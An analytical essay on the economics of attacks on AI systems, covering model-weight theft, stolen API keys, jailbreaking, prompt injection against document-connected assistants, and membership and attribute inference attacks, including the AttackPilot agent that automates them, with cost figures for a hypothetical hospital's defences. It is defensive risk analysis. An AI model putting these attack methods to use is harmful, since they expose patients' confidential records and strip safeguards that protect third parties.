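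Free open-weight models further reduce the gain from stealing a model. If a free model is good enough for writing phishing emails, a stolen one is worth only the difference in quality between them. ReliaQuest reports that criminals are moving to open-weight models with fewer safeguards, as well as jailbreaking commercial ones. Flashpoint reports that some now run customised models on their own hardware. Even criminals who want their own model have little need to steal one unless no free model can do the job.

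Even UNC6508, the Chinese state-backed group, appears to have used a free model. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects the group installed an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had broken into. The victims supplied the computing power, and no AI company could monitor the group's prompts.

These reasons do not apply to every model. The hospital's 14-gigabyte file fits on a single gaming graphics card, so a thief could run it. Extortionists do not even need to run what they steal. When thieves took a healthcare company's proprietary model, *V* was the ransom, and its size depended on how badly the company wanted to keep the model secret. A company that builds its own specialised model therefore has more reason to fear theft than one that rents a model everyone can use.

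### Skill and uncertain answers

Inference attacks on training data require many technical choices. Wu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *AttackPilot*, count the ways to set one up. The attacker has to choose a dataset for the shadow model and a label for it to predict, then a model design and training settings. If dataset *i* has *L*ᵢ possible labels, there are *M* designs, and setting *j* has *k*ⱼ possible values, the number of combinations is

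( Σᵢ *L*ᵢ ) · *M* · ∏ⱼ *k*ⱼ

Ten datasets with three labels each, five designs, and four settings with five values each give 93,750 possible shadow models. An expert can rule out nearly all of them, but a beginner may choose one that behaves nothing like the target.

The beginner may also never find out that he chose the wrong attack. A thief can check a stolen API key with one small request, but someone who runs a membership test against the hospital gets a probability and usually cannot check whether the neighbour's record was in the training data. When few candidates are members, even an accurate test flags mostly non-members, which makes its results hard to sell.

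Distillation is common even though it is also an inference attack. A company that trains its model on millions of another model's answers can tolerate some bad ones and measure whether its own model has improved. The copyright plaintiffs could check extracted passages against their own articles. Uncertainty therefore mainly discourages attackers who need to be right about one particular person and can't confirm the answer.

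### Agents that run the attacks

Wu and colleagues built AttackPilot so that service owners, auditors and regulators without this expertise could run inference attacks. The user gives it access to a model's interface, briefly describes the model's task, and specifies the input and output formats. One AI agent decides which attacks are possible and starts a separate agent for each. These agents choose the data, model design and settings, run the attacks, and write a report that a non-expert can understand.

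The researchers tested AttackPilot on 20 image classifiers that they had trained themselves, using four model designs and five datasets. They limited each run to five hours and 50 steps. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the underlying model, AttackPilot completed every possible attack in all five runs on each classifier. A general-purpose research agent did so in 26.3 per cent of runs. An AttackPilot run took 17 minutes on average and cost $0.627 in model fees. At that rate, testing 1,000 similar services one after another would take about 12 days and cost $627, plus the cost of training the shadow models.

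| Attack | AttackPilot | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference, accuracy | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| Inferring a hidden attribute, accuracy | 72.4% | 74.8% |
| Imitating the model, accuracy of the copy | 52.0% | 49.2% |

The expert knew how the targets had been trained but used a standard tool with its default settings, so the comparison doesn't show that AttackPilot matches the best a specialist could do. The agents also started with working attack scripts, suitable datasets and detailed guidelines for each step. An attacker testing the hospital's model would still have to find similar patient records.

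AttackPilot's accuracy figures probably overstate the danger to a well-trained model. It used simpler membership tests than the likelihood-ratio attack, yet it was about 76 to 86 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.8 per cent for the likelihood-ratio attack in the study by Carlini and colleagues. AttackPilot's target models must have been easier to attack, probably because they overfitted more. Wu and colleagues also did not report how many members AttackPilot found at very low false-positive rates, so in a realistic search, most of the records it labels as members might still be non-members.

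AttackPilot does not test language models because strong attacks on them require more computing power than the team had. An agent can choose the settings for shadow models, but training the models still costs money. AttackPilot greatly reduces the expertise part of *C* in the earlier formula but does little to raise *V*. The shortage of skilled attackers no longer gives small classifiers much protection.

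Agents have also improved since the experiment. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and even among the models Wu and colleagues compared, newer ones did better. The open-weight Mixtral and Llama 3.1 often repeated the same action until they ran out of steps, while the newer DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 18 of the 20 classifiers. The researchers require people to apply for access to their software and plan to review each applicant, but a capable attacker could build something similar.

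### Private fine-tuning and state attackers

Companies could make inference attacks more profitable by training models on their own records. Both *p* and *V* would rise, because the records are confidential and fine-tuned models can readily leak them, as Al Sahili and colleagues found. LB.ua reports that large companies increasingly want to run specially adapted models on their own servers, and that these will also become targets.

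But a company that fine-tunes a model on its letters will often connect its assistant to the same letters. Prompt injection will then usually be easier than an inference attack, because it can return a whole current letter and the attacker doesn't have to guess whether the text is genuine. Inference attacks would become more attractive if the company secured the connected documents well but didn't limit how many questions an attacker could ask the model.

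States have different reasons to steal weights. A well-funded intelligence service can buy the hardware to run a model, and it may value secrecy more than low cost. If it uses a stolen key, the provider can read its questions and cut it off. With its own copy of the weights, it could remove the model's safeguards and look for flaws in other countries' software without the provider knowing. Such a service can also take a long time over a theft. UNC6508 kept access to some research networks for more than a year, according to Ticong. Its attacks on AI research suggest that free models did not meet all its needs, although there is no public evidence that it took a frontier model's weights.

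### Rare thefts and daily attacks

Companies have good reason to protect weights first, even if weight theft is rare. A company that discovers its API key has been stolen can cancel the key and dispute the bill. It can fix an application that leaks documents, although it cannot take back what has already leaked. But if its weights are stolen, it can never again be sure who is running the model or why. If the model can find serious software flaws, people who were never the company's customers may be harmed for years.

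On this view, companies should compare expected losses rather than the number of incidents. Suppose that each year the hospital has a 20 per cent chance of an LLMjacking attack that costs $100,000, and a 0.2 per cent chance of a theft of model weights that costs $10 million. The expected annual loss from each is $20,000, even though the LLMjacking attack is 100 times as likely.

Defenders with limited money should compare how much each measure reduces their losses, although the usual advice is to fix first what attackers exploit every day. If putting $10,000 into spending caps and expiring keys prevents 90 per cent of the LLMjacking losses, it saves the hospital $18,000 a year. If putting the same sum into protecting the weights halves the risk of their theft, it saves $10,000. In that case, the hospital should deal with the keys first. It will also find out fairly soon whether those measures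 work, because strangers keep trying its keys and open servers. If nobody steals the weights for five years, the hospital will not know whether its protection worked or nobody tried.

The reply is convincing for the hospital under these assumptions, but much less so for a developer of frontier models. If a theft of the weights would cost $50 million, halving the risk would save $50,000 a year, and protecting the weights would come first. Nobody has reliable figures for the probability of such a theft, and a large enough guess about the damage could justify almost any expense. A developer will probably also underestimate the damage if most of it would fall on other people, which is a reason for governments to set minimum standards for the most capable models.

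A stolen frontier model may do less damage over time, because it loses value as better free models appear. A ten-year-old copy may be of only historical interest. The harm to the hospital's patients does not fade in this way. If the stolen weights reveal that a woman has an inherited disease, the information will still be true in ten years and may also concern her children.

The two priorities overlap because the same login can open both the AI service and the storage that holds the weights. Expiring tokens, hardware keys and narrow permissions reduce both risks. A spending cap only helps against a stolen API key, while a limit on outgoing data only helps protect the weights file. With a small budget, the hospital could start with the shared measures, add the spending cap, and then allow only the server that runs the model to read the 14-gigabyte file.
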